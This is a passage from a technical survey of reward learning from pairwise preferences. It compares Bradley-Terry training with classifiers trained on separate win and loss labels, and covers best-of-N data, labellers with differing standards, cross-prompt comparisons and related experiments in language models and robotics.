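- The chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the reward gap.
- All the labellers apply the same standard.

Sun and colleagues' condition on mistakes allows the chance that a labeller picks the better trajectory to be any increasing function of the reward gap, from one half up to certainty. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are both cases of this.

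This condition fails when some trajectories are harder to judge than others. Suppose the trajectory worth 3 is a proof that labellers can't follow, so they guess in every comparison that includes it. Its win probability falls from 0.85 to 0.50, and the win probability of the trajectory worth 2 rises from 0.63 to 0.70. The best trajectory now ranks below the second best, even though opponents are still chosen at random.

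Sun and colleagues also show how Bradley-Terry noise could arise from annotators' biases. They assume that each response has one true value, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the annotator always picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between the annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution for every pair, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Annotators can disagree without violating the conditions, provided their biases don't favour one sort of response over another.

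### Pairs from the same prompt

Language model datasets usually violate the common-population condition, because each response competes only with other responses to its own prompt. If those opponents are random, all the responses to one prompt face the same population, so their win probabilities rank them correctly. Win probabilities can't be compared across prompts, however. A sound answer to an easy prompt and a useless answer to a hard one may both win half the time, because each competes with answers of similar quality.

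The fixed pairs in the table and the earlier arithmetic and summary examples are extreme cases, with two responses per prompt. The wrong answer "407" wins 69% of its comparisons, and the accurate but wordy summary wins 12%, so a classifier trained on these labels would score the wrong answer higher than the accurate summary. This does no harm if developers use the scores only to choose among responses to the same prompt.

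Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts instead. Under their assumptions about how rewards vary, this increases the average size of the reward gap between the two responses, which makes the better one easier to identify. For example, if the gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a Bradley-Terry labeller chooses correctly about 67% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, this rises to 78%.

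This proposal has two weaknesses. Some of the extra gap comes from differences between the prompts, so a correct label may show only that one prompt was easier, which doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same prompt. People may also find these comparisons strange, because it isn't obvious what makes a summary better than a piece of arithmetic. Sun and colleagues simulated their annotators with existing reward models, which can score any response, so their experiments don't settle whether people can make such judgements consistently. In robotics, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* instead starts both trajectories in each comparison from the same state so that people can compare them.

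### Opponents chosen for information

In active learning, opponents are deliberately not random. The algorithm selects the comparisons that should be most informative, so that fewer labels are needed. In the robotics work that introduced batch active querying, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the next car. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible weights w and updates it after each batch of answers.

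*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* selects questions by "volume removal". For each possible answer, the algorithm calculates how much of the distribution that answer would eliminate. It then looks for the pair that maximises the smaller of the two amounts:

$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1-p(A\succ B\mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1-p(B\succ A\mid w)]\big\}$$

The two amounts add up to 1, so the smaller one is at most one half, which it reaches when the algorithm assigns both answers equal probability. Each trajectory in an ideal question therefore has an expected win rate of 50%, whether it is excellent or terrible.

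Two identical trajectories would also score perfectly on this measure, even though comparing them would provide no information. The 2024 method instead uses mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. This favours pairs for which plausible reward functions confidently predict different answers.

The ten most informative questions may be nearly identical, so a batch also needs variety. The 2024 algorithm starts with 500,000 random pairs and keeps the 200 that are individually most informative. There are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of those, too many to check, so the algorithm adds questions one at a time using a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items.

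In simulations with 100 random reward functions per task, this method recovered the true weights better than the other batch methods in four of five tasks. Batch methods took about three to four seconds to generate each question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for an earlier method that chose questions one at a time. Batching requires more questions because the algorithm chooses the later ones in a batch before the earlier ones are answered. The 2018 paper's worst-case guarantee therefore allows b times as many questions for batches of size b, since its proof assumes that only one question in each batch is useful.

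Selective pairing makes win rates hard to interpret. Suppose an algorithm compares only neighbours in the four-trajectory example, pairing 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 3 equally often. The win rates are 0.27, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.73. The middle two are tied because the better one faced stronger opponents. A Bradley-Terry model recovers the full order and all three gaps from the same labels because it accounts for each opponent's reward and the comparisons connect all four trajectories. The robotics method also uses both trajectories in a pair to update its reward estimate, so it can freely choose which pairs to compare.

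The trajectories in these simulations came from random actions, so the winners were often poor examples of driving or landing a spacecraft. The algorithm could still learn what people wanted by comparing bad trajectories, provided the trajectories covered a wide enough range of features. Labelling each winner "good" would have lost this advantage. For a similar reason, the 2024 paper distinguishes preference queries from ordinary classification, where labels are "directly and persistently associated" with individual data points.

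### Best-of-N preference data

In best-of-N preference data, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and a person or a reward model picks the best one as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst of the N or a random one of the others. With N = 2, this is an ordinary pairwise comparison.

A larger N makes a win stronger evidence that a response is good for its population, but it can make a loss weaker evidence that a response is bad. The table gives the probabilities when the judge makes no mistakes:

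| N | Chosen response is above the median | Random rejected response is above the median | Worst response is above the median |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 94% | 35% | 6% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 47% | under 0.1% |

With N = 16, the winner is almost certainly better than the median response. A random loser is nearly as likely to be above the median as below it, because almost any response would lose to the best of 16. Labelling winners good and losers bad therefore makes most sense when the loser is the worst of a large set. Even then, "good" means good for this language model on this prompt, so if the model can't do the arithmetic, the best of 16 answers may still be wrong.

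The value of N also moves the boundary that a win-or-loss classifier would learn. When the rejected response is random, a response is equally likely to appear as a winner or a loser at the 50th percentile for N = 2, the 63rd for N = 4, and the 83rd for N = 16. The same response can therefore switch from "probably a winner" to "probably a loser" as N increases.

#### What the Bradley-Terry model learns from it

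An earlier result by Pukdee and colleagues shows what the Bradley-Terry model learns if winners and losers come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋. The preference probabilities then fit the model exactly, and the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

plus a constant for each prompt. A classifier trained on equal numbers of winners and losers learns this same log ratio as its logit. With independent winners and losers, therefore, discarding the pairing loses nothing in principle.

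Developers can arrange this independence by taking every winner from a strong generator and every loser from a weak one. The reward then measures how typical a response is of the strong generator, including its habits. Suppose the strong generator ends 80% of its responses with a summary and the weak one 20%, and that whether a summary appears doesn't depend on the rest of the response. Having a summary then contributes log(0.8/0.2) to the reward, and lacking one contributes log(0.2/0.8). Adding a summary therefore raises the reward by log 16, or about 2.77, even if readers find it useless.

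Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply the result to best-of-N data. They begin with a simplified version in which the rejected response comes independently from the same language model. Let F be the share of the model's responses that a given response beats, which is its marginal win probability under a perfect judge. When there are many possible responses and none is very likely, their formula for the learned reward becomes approximately

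$$r(x,y)\approx(N-1)\log F(x,y)+\text{constant}$$

If the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N, log F becomes log(F/(1 − F)), the logit of that win probability. Both versions rank the responses to a prompt correctly.

The size of the reward gaps doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers a response, because it depends on N even when the responses and the judge's opinion of them stay the same. In the first version, the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.59 for N = 2, 1.76 for N = 4 and 8.8 for N = 16. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps would mean that the better response wins 64%, 85% and over 99.9% of the time.

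In practice, both responses usually come from the same set of N, so they aren't independent. If the judge makes no mistakes, the better response in a given pair always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the learned reward gap grows, and the data no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. But if the rewards are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified version as N increases. The bound on the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is chosen at random, and exponentially when it is the worst.

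#### Choosing N

Larger sets widen the reward gaps, which makes the order easier to learn from few labels. They also concentrate the comparisons on a few top responses. As N grows, the comparison graph for the simplified version approaches a star with the best response at its centre, and responses in the middle of the reward range are rarely compared.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this trade-off on artificial data with 20 random seeds. With few comparisons, larger sets gave better accuracy. With 8,192 or more comparisons, N = 2 matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

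They also trained reward models on responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using another reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave about the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2. The larger sets needed a quarter as many labels but twice as many generated responses. As the data grew, small sets matched the accuracy of larger ones but never exceeded it, so only the artificial data supports the predicted reversal.

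The gap between two responses grows faster with N when the language model produces many responses whose quality falls between theirs. In a test on safety data with N = 4, adding more low-scoring responses to the population improved accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. The proposed explanation is that mediocre responses help to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. A population of the best available responses therefore isn't necessarily the most useful one for learning a reward.

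### Labellers with different standards

If labellers want different things, the marginal win probability can rank trajectories incorrectly even when opponents are random. In the 2024 paper's robotics user study, ten people judged simulated throws and could choose either of two baskets as the target. Their learned preferences fell into four groups, with some people preferring the near basket and others the far one. The study fitted a separate reward for each person, which avoids this problem, but language model developers often pool everyone's labels.

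*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion they used. For example, one part of an Anthropic dataset records which response is more helpful, and another records which is less harmful. If a developer merges the two parts, the reward model's input doesn't show which criterion a label reflects.

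Their main example is a college admissions chatbot. Low-income students need to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of financial aid, but most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather read something else. Suppose 80% of users lose 0.1 units of value when a response mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant adds 1.92 units on average. But a response that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons with one that doesn't, and the data don't show how much the minority gains.

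#### Why Bradley-Terry training follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when labellers compare uniformly random pairs, the Bradley-Terry reward ranks alternatives by their marginal win probabilities. In voting theory this rule is the Borda count. The reason is that, at the lowest loss, the upward and downward pushes on each reward cancel, so the wins that the model predicts for an alternative match the wins it actually gets:

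$$\sum_b p(a,b)=\sum_b\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of labels that prefer a to b, and û is the learned reward. The right-hand side increases with û(a), so an alternative with more wins must have a higher reward. The theorem includes a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a unique solution without changing the order. It also assumes that the model can give every alternative its own score.

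Suppose 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. C's average is 20%. The reward model therefore puts B first, even though most labellers prefer A. The fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that B beats A about 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

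B leads only because C is included. Without C, A and B would be compared only with each other, and A would come first. Changing the population of responses alters the win probabilities, but it can change their order only when the comparisons use more than one standard. In that case, the choice of which responses to include partly determines whose preferences the ranking reflects.

The learned ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. Pukdee and colleagues' earlier analysis shows that Bradley-Terry training minimises the mismatch between the true and predicted preference probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If labellers compared A with B far more often than either with C, the model would fit that 60% majority closely and put A first. The equivalence with the Borda count holds when pairs are chosen uniformly at random, so it would not hold if an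 active learning algorithm or best-of-N selection chose them.

Labellers can exploit this system. If everyone in the 60% majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.40 and C's would rise to 0.50. A, the majority's favourite, would then come first with its unchanged 0.60, even though the false comparison didn't involve A. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences, although doing so effectively requires some idea of what the others will say.

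#### Scores with a spread

Their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In the example, A would get a wide range because some labellers put it first and others put it last. B would get a narrower range because everyone ranks it first or second. Developers can tell from a wide range that a single score would hide a disagreement.

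The researchers tested this on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their method detected the conflict between the two aims without information about which part each label came from. They also penalised responses with a wide range of scores. This made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so the responses they produce tend to score well on one and badly on the other.

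The same caution could backfire in the Pell Grant example. A response that greatly helps a minority and mildly annoys everyone else would probably also have a wide range, so a penalty would push it further down. The method can reveal disagreement among labellers, but someone still has to decide how to handle it.

Absolute scores have an advantage here. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression on numerical ratings recovers the average value across hidden contexts. In the Pell Grant example, the average would reflect the full size of the minority's gain of 10. However, this requires people to report values on a common scale, which tends to be the main weakness of ratings.

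### Whether there is a true reward to recover

So far, the marginal win probability has stood in for an unseen reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that if people only ever make comparisons, it isn't clear that any true numerical reward exists beyond the order those comparisons imply. They therefore measure a language model by its win rate against a reference population, counting a tie as half a win. This win rate is the average marginal win probability of the model's responses under a perfect judge.

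The Bradley-Terry model offers a possible answer, because it estimates reward gaps from how often labellers disagree. If A beats B 69% of the time, the gap is 0.8. But the 69% could mean that every labeller is slightly unsure, or that 69% of them firmly prefer A and 31% firmly prefer B. The comparisons look the same in both cases unless the dataset records who made them, so reading the gap as strength of preference requires an assumption about the source of the noise.

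This hardly matters for choosing the best of several responses. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model needs only to rank the responses correctly, since any increasing transformation of the reward selects the same winner. It matters more when developers judge a language model by its average reward. Suppose one model earns a reward of 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always earns 1.8. The first has the higher average, 2.0, but against opponents drawn from the four example trajectories it wins only 39% of the time, compared with 56% for the second. Someone who believes the rewards measure real benefits should therefore choose the first model, while someone who thinks only the comparisons are meaningful should choose the second.

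Majority preferences may not even put the responses in a consistent order. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two-thirds of labellers then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each response has a marginal win probability of one half, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same reward. It therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for each response in every pair, although labellers split two to one.

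## How well do reward models trained on separate win and loss labels work?

A classifier trained on separate win and loss labels can rank trajectories correctly if they all face the same random opponents. Real datasets rarely meet this condition exactly, so the classifier needs to be tested against Bradley-Terry training. Sun and colleagues tested both on language model responses, and other researchers have tried similar methods on simulated robots. Separate labels worked better when many comparisons contained mistakes, but the results were mixed when the labels were accurate.

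### Training the classifier

Each comparison supplies two training examples: an embedding of the winner labelled 1 and an embedding of the loser labelled 0. The logit of a classifier trained on these examples serves as the reward. Because the classifier takes one response at a time, developers can use any standard classification method. Bradley-Terry training has to run the same model on both responses and compute the loss from the difference between their scores. Sun and colleagues therefore used only neural networks for Bradley-Terry training, but built classifiers with both neural networks and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

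If the winner's logit is s_w and the loser's is s_l, the two examples from one comparison have a combined loss of

$$L_{\text{clf}}=-\log\sigma(s_w)-\log\sigma(-s_l)$$

In the arithmetic example, "407" beats "41", and their scores are 1.2 and 0.4. The classification loss is 0.26 + 0.91, or about 1.18, and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.37. Subtracting 0.8 from both scores lowers the classification loss to 1.03 and leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Training with the classification loss therefore sets a zero point for the scores. Over a whole dataset, a score of zero means an even chance of winning, which may be far from the boundary between good and bad answers.

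### How classification errors limit ranking errors

Sun and colleagues justify the classifier by a property they call order consistency. A learned reward r̂ has this property if it ranks every two responses in the same order as the true reward r:

$$\big(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B)\big)\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)>0$$

Nobody observes the true reward, so reward models have to be trained to agree with the labels. This is sensible even when labellers make mistakes, provided they are right more often than wrong. If labellers choose the better response 80% of the time, a model that ranks the pair correctly agrees with 80% of their labels, while a model that reverses the pair agrees with 20%. With unlimited data, the model that agrees most with the labels is therefore the one that ranks the pair correctly.

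The classifier never compares two responses during training, but its errors still limit how often it can rank a pair incorrectly. If it classifies both responses correctly, the winner's logit is positive and the loser's is negative, so the winner scores higher. A wrongly ranked pair must therefore contain at least one classification error, which gives

$$P(s_w\le s_l)\ \le\ P(s_w\le 0)+P(s_l\ge 0)$$

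Similarly, the classification loss for a pair is always larger than the Bradley-Terry loss for the same scores, as multiplying out the terms inside the logarithms shows. A small classification loss therefore guarantees a small Bradley-Terry loss.

This bound can be loose. Suppose the four trajectories have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the better one always wins. A classifier that gives positive logits to the top two and negative logits to the others makes one error when 0 meets 1 and another when 2 meets 3. The bound therefore allows up to two of the six possible pairs to be in the wrong order. But if the logits increase with reward, all six are in the right order.

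Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee about the true order, but it requires very accurate labels. The model must disagree with fewer than 15% of new labels, which is impossible if labellers make random mistakes more often than that. Even when the model disagrees with only 0.25% of new labels, one version of the guarantee requires labellers to be right at least 97.3% of the time on nearly every comparison, and it ensures only that the model ranks about 75% of pairs correctly. The evidence for using classifiers with noisy labels is therefore mainly experimental.

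### The language model experiments

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments. They generated responses with the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and with a version of each that they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts. They generated ten responses to each training prompt and built comparisons from them.

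The researchers used an existing reward model in place of human labellers. It gave every response a "golden" reward, which they treated as the truth. The simulated labeller chose the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the two golden rewards, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The researchers varied β from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%, and varied the number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000.

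The researchers tested each reward model on about 2,300 new prompts per dataset, generating 500 responses to each prompt. They selected the response that the reward model scored highest and measured how much this improved the golden reward. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

Classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley-Terry models did. At the default noise level, they did better with every number of comparisons tested. Their performance also fell less as the error rate rose, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Classifiers also generally did better on two more datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

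One possible explanation is that Bradley-Terry training takes account of the opponent, which the classifier ignores. Knowing the opponent should help when labels are accurate, but when many are wrong, that information is less reliable and a Bradley-Terry model may fit the mistakes too closely. The experiments don't isolate this cause, however. The researchers also used the same default training settings throughout, so tuning them for each noise level might narrow the gap.

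#### Are human labels noisy enough?

The 10% threshold matters because human labels probably contain more errors than that. Suppose each judgement has the same independent chance e of being wrong. Two judgements of the same pair then agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

An error rate of 10% would produce 82% agreement. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, which implies an error rate of 20%. Both error rates fall in the range where the classifiers did better.

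These are rough estimates. Some people may have changed their minds, and some labellers may have wanted different things. But even for comparisons that people in the memory study had first called clear-cut, the agreement rate was only 73.9%, well below 82%.

The kind of labelling error matters as well as the rate. The simulated labellers made most of their errors on close comparisons, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) similarly reports that human errors are more common when the stated preference is slight. It uses this pattern to improve Bradley-Terry training instead of replacing it. Its "scaled" loss multiplies the usual loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 for slight to 3 for strong, so the labels most likely to be wrong have less influence. If the model gives the loser a reward one point higher than the winner's, the loss is 1.31 for a slight preference and 3.94 for a strong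 one.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues also tested whether labellers should compare responses to different prompts. They kept the number of labels the same but drew the two responses in each comparison at random from the whole dataset. This produced new judgements about cross-prompt pairs, whereas some methods infer those judgements from existing same-prompt labels.

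With 40,000 comparisons at the default noise level, cross-prompt labels led to better response choices than same-prompt labels for both Bradley-Terry models and classifiers. For classifiers, random cross-prompt pairing also draws every response's opponents from the same population, as the definition of marginal win probability requires.

This fits the prediction that cross-prompt pairs are easier to label because their reward gaps tend to be larger. Two further experiments support this explanation. The researchers ranked ten responses to each prompt by golden reward and then built two kinds of same-prompt dataset:

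- **Similar pairs** contained the two middle-ranked responses. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the choice of responses at all, and switching to cross-prompt pairs helped substantially.
- **Diverse pairs** contained the best and worst responses. The benefit of cross-prompt comparisons shrank, although they did no obvious harm.

Across the experiments, cross-prompt labels helped most when the responses to each prompt were close in reward. Random pairs of responses were about as close as pairs chosen to be similar, so ordinary datasets may have room for improvement. Choosing the best and worst responses might solve the same problem, but it requires a reward model before one has been trained.

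All of this assumes that labellers can judge responses to different prompts on one scale. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that comparing responses across prompts makes sense if people base their choices on a single reward that applies to every prompt. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning probably leaves its responses comparable. But if the reward changes sharply from one prompt to another, what the model learns about one may not help with the other.

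Another way to make scores comparable across prompts is to collect absolute labels. *WildReward* (2026) extracts feedback from people's conversations with chatbots and trains a model to predict the feedback's level on an ordered scale. The model scored acceptable responses above unacceptable ones, including those from different conversations, significantly more often than several Bradley-Terry reward models did. This result doesn't show that splitting comparisons into win and loss labels would work equally well, because the losing response may have been acceptable.

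### What the simulations leave out

Sun and colleagues used golden rewards both to generate the labels and to measure the results. This let them control the error rate precisely. It also ensured that every label followed the same standard and that mistakes depended only on the reward gap, but neither may be true of human labels.

The reward models were also unusually small. The researchers computed the embeddings once with Gemma 2B and trained only a three-layer network or a set of decision trees on top. This kept the 12,000 runs to about 6,000 hours of processor time. Developers usually train the language model as part of the reward model, which changes the embeddings and could change which method works better.

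Finally, the test used best-of-500 sampling, not reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of scores among responses to the same prompt, so it can't detect the classifier's compressed reward gaps, which could matter in reinforcement learning, or its unreliable ranking across prompts.

Evidence from larger models and human labels doesn't resolve these issues. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used human preferences to train reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but it used the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, so it didn't test separate labels. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the most popular choice for reward modelling and also discusses regression models that learn from scores for qualities such as correctness and coherence. Like the feedback in WildReward, those scores are given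 as absolute labels rather than converted from comparisons.

### Binary labels in control tasks

In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) test separate win and loss labels on control tasks without training a reward model. They give a reward of +1 to every step of a winning trajectory and −1 to every step of a losing one. A standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on these rewards, learning from recorded behaviour without trying new actions.

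Xu and colleagues prove that these labels fit the comparisons as well as possible if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair appears more than once in the dataset. Raising any reward in a winning trajectory lowers the loss, as does lowering any reward in a losing one, so the best rewards are 1 throughout winning trajectories and −1 throughout losing ones. The result holds for any loss that falls as the predicted probability of the observed choice rises.

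The limits of +1 and −1 keep the scores of an isolated pair from growing apart without bound, but they don't show that the winner was good or the loser bad. Suppose two 20-step trajectories have true total rewards of 5.4 and 4.6. A Bradley-Terry labeller prefers the first 69% of the time, but the binary labels always give the winner a total of 20 and the loser −20, even when the labeller mistakenly picks the second.

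Such crude labels can still be useful when an algorithm averages them over many similar situations. If the same state and action appear in several trajectories and a share p of their labels are wins, the average label is

$$p\cdot(+1)+(1-p)\cdot(-1)=2p-1$$

A step with 75% wins therefore has an average reward of 0.5, and one with equal numbers of wins and losses has an average of 0. The average reward is the win rate on a different scale. Neural networks may average labels in a similar way across states that are similar but not identical, which could explain why the method works even when no state appears twice.

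Xu and colleagues also show that, for each pair, fitting a reward model to these labels with absolute error updates its parameters in the same direction as ordinary preference training with the Bradley-Terry model. Bradley-Terry updates become smaller once the model predicts the winner confidently, whereas updates from binary labels stay at full strength until the rewards reach their limits.

#### Results without shared trajectories

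The tests used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour from simulated control tasks. Xu and colleagues drew random pairs of 20-step clips and generated labels from the true rewards using the Bradley-Terry model. They compared their method with an ordinary reward model and with inverse preference learning (IPL), which learns directly from preferences. IPL had more behaviour to learn from because it could also use the full D4RL dataset, without its rewards.

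The table gives average scores, where 100 is expert performance. "Medium" data come from a partly trained agent, "replay" data from its training history, and "expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour.

| Task and data | True rewards | Binary labels | Reward model | IPL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 98.1 | 75.9 | 56.5 | 39.7 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 62.6 | 61.7 | 57.4 | 21.1 |
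| HalfCheetah, expert | 87.1 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 34.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 57.2 | 36.4 | 43.4 | 51.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 94.1 | 28.5 | 24.4 | 7.5 |
| Hopper, expert | 97.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 28.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 80.8 | 49.7 | 58.6 | 67.3 |
| Walker2d, replay | 75.4 | 34.9 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| Walker2d, expert | 111.7 | 109.9 | 90.1 | 85.8 |

Binary labels scored higher than the reward model on seven of the nine datasets, averaging 65 compared with 56. They did worse than both other preference methods on the medium data for Hopper and Walker2d. Some of the differences are uncertain, since the reward model's score on Walker2d expert data had a spread of ±35 points.

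With binary labels, scores on all three expert datasets were close to or above those from true rewards. This is probably because these datasets mix expert behaviour with much weaker behaviour, so the winner of a random comparison is often the expert. Results were much poorer on the replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, though binary labels still beat the reward model. When Xu and colleagues reduced the amount of preference data, performance also fell more slowly with binary labels than with reward modelling.

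#### Results with shared trajectories

The proof that binary labels are optimal no longer applies when the same clip appears in several comparisons. Xu and colleagues tested this case by comparing some clips with several others. In one setting, where 80% of the pairs contained a repeated clip, training on binary labels still worked better than training on a reward model's scores.

The larger gap in average reward between preferred and rejected clips is weak evidence for their suggestion that binary labels keep more information. The gap was 1.58 to 1.93 with binary labels, compared with 0.31 to 0.42 with the reward model. But a clip that only wins gets +1 and a clip that only loses gets −1, so the binary method creates a gap of nearly 2 by construction. It would do this even with random labels if few clips appeared more than once.

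A second test collected ten simulated labels for each pair. Binary labels worked at least as well as the reward model on the two datasets tested. If one clip wins seven of the ten comparisons, its average label is 0.4 and its opponent's is −0.4. Repeated labels therefore show how decisive the preference is within a pair, but not how either clip compares with the rest of the dataset.

### Scoring by similarity to the winners

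Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, also separate winners from losers. Their method, SARA, learns what the winners have in common and rewards behaviour that resembles them, without training a classifier.

SARA puts all the winning trajectories in one set and all the losing trajectories in another. If a person judged two trajectories equally good, both go in both sets. A neural network converts each trajectory into a list of numbers. The training program then randomly divides each set into two subsets, and a second network combines the trajectories in each subset into a single representation. Training pulls the representations of the two winning subsets together and pushes them away from those of the losing subsets.

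The program reshuffles the subsets throughout training. A mislabelled trajectory therefore keeps appearing with different companions, and the network has to rely on patterns that most of the set shares. After training, SARA combines all the winners into one fixed representation, z*. The reward at step t is

$$r_t=\cos(z_t,z^*)$$

where z_t represents the trajectory up to that step. The cosine is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Rajaram and colleagues also tried subtracting the similarity to the losers, but found that ignoring it worked best. They cite Sun and colleagues' classifier as theoretical support for learning from individual labels, although they leave a full analysis of the cosine reward to future work.

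#### Results under label errors

Rajaram and colleagues used human comparisons of 100-step clips from D4RL, with either 100 or 500 pairs per task. Their main tests covered six datasets from two walking robots and a simulated kitchen. They compared SARA with three methods:

- **Preference Transformer** trains a reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss.
- **Preference Transformer with filtering** also ignores up to 30% of the comparisons, choosing those that fit the model worst.
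- **DPPO** learns how to act directly from predicted preferences, without a reward model.

They repeated the tests after removing ties, after flipping 20% of the labels that weren't ties, and with error-free labels computed from the true rewards. Averaging their published scores over the six datasets gives:

| Labels | Preference Transformer | With filtering | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
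| Original human labels | 76.8 | 75.4 | 69.5 | 77.8 |
| Human labels without ties | 74.0 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 78.0 |
| Human labels with 20% flipped | 67.0 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 77.7 |
| Computed from true rewards | 67.3 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 79.2 |

SARA had almost no advantage over the Preference Transformer with the original human labels. After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, the Preference Transformer lost nearly ten points, while SARA's average hardly changed. SARA had the highest score on five of the six datasets in that test.

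Rajaram and colleagues report that, with flipped labels, SARA improved on the other methods by an average of 31%. Its average was 9% higher than the strongest alternative's, the Preference Transformer with filtering, which still uses a Bradley-Terry loss. Filtering alone closed about 40% of the gap between the ordinary Preference Transformer and SARA, so pairwise training can achieve part of SARA's advantage.

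The flipped labels also differ from ordinary human mistakes because the researchers flipped them at random, so an obvious comparison was as likely to be mislabeled as a close one. A wrong label on an obvious comparison produces a large gradient in Bradley-Terry training, so the test may exaggerate the damage that human errors would cause.

When labels were accurate, neither training on separate labels nor Bradley-Terry training was consistently better. With labels computed from the true rewards, SARA scored 87.4 on Hopper replay data and the Preference Transformer scored 38.4. But on one of the kitchen datasets, SARA scored 56.1 and the Preference Transformer scored 68.3. With the original human labels, DPPO beat SARA by 28 points on Hopper expert data.

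The benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of reward accuracy. An agent trained on the true rewards averaged 76.2 on the same six datasets, slightly below SARA in every row of the table. SARA's rewards can't be more accurate than the true ones, so the scores must also depend on how easily the algorithm learns from a given reward. Choi and colleagues also warned that agents can do well on D4RL, the older benchmark, even with wrong rewards.

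SARA was useful for checking whether the winners were good. In the human-labelled Hopper replay data, some trajectories lay far from both the typical winner and the typical loser, and most of these had low true rewards even when people had preferred them. Removing such trajectories might help an agent that learns by imitation, but Rajaram and colleagues didn't train one to test this.

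## Can every winner in a minibatch be set against every loser?

SARA pools the winners from different comparisons without comparing any one of them with a particular loser. Other methods treat every winner in a minibatch as better than every loser, which is version (b) of the claim about batches. With M labelled pairs, this produces M² comparisons. People judged M of them, and the training program infers the other M(M − 1).

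A contrast matrix lays these out with a row for each winner and a column for each loser. For the arithmetic and summary prompts, it looks like this:

| | Loser B: "41" | Loser D: wordy summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner A: "407"** | judged | inferred |
| **Winner C: tight summary** | inferred | judged |

In a matrix that sets every winner in a minibatch against every loser, the judged comparisons lie on the diagonal. A minibatch of eight pairs gives 64 comparisons, of which eight were judged and 56 are inferred. Sun and colleagues' experiments also used cross-prompt comparisons, but a simulated labeller judged each of those pairs.

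### The best case for random pairs

Suppose the labels contain no errors and the trajectories' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. The winner of one pair has the higher of two rewards, X₁ and X₂, and the loser of another pair has the lower of X₃ and X₄. Inferring that this winner is better than this loser is therefore wrong only if X₁ and X₂ are both below X₃ and X₄.

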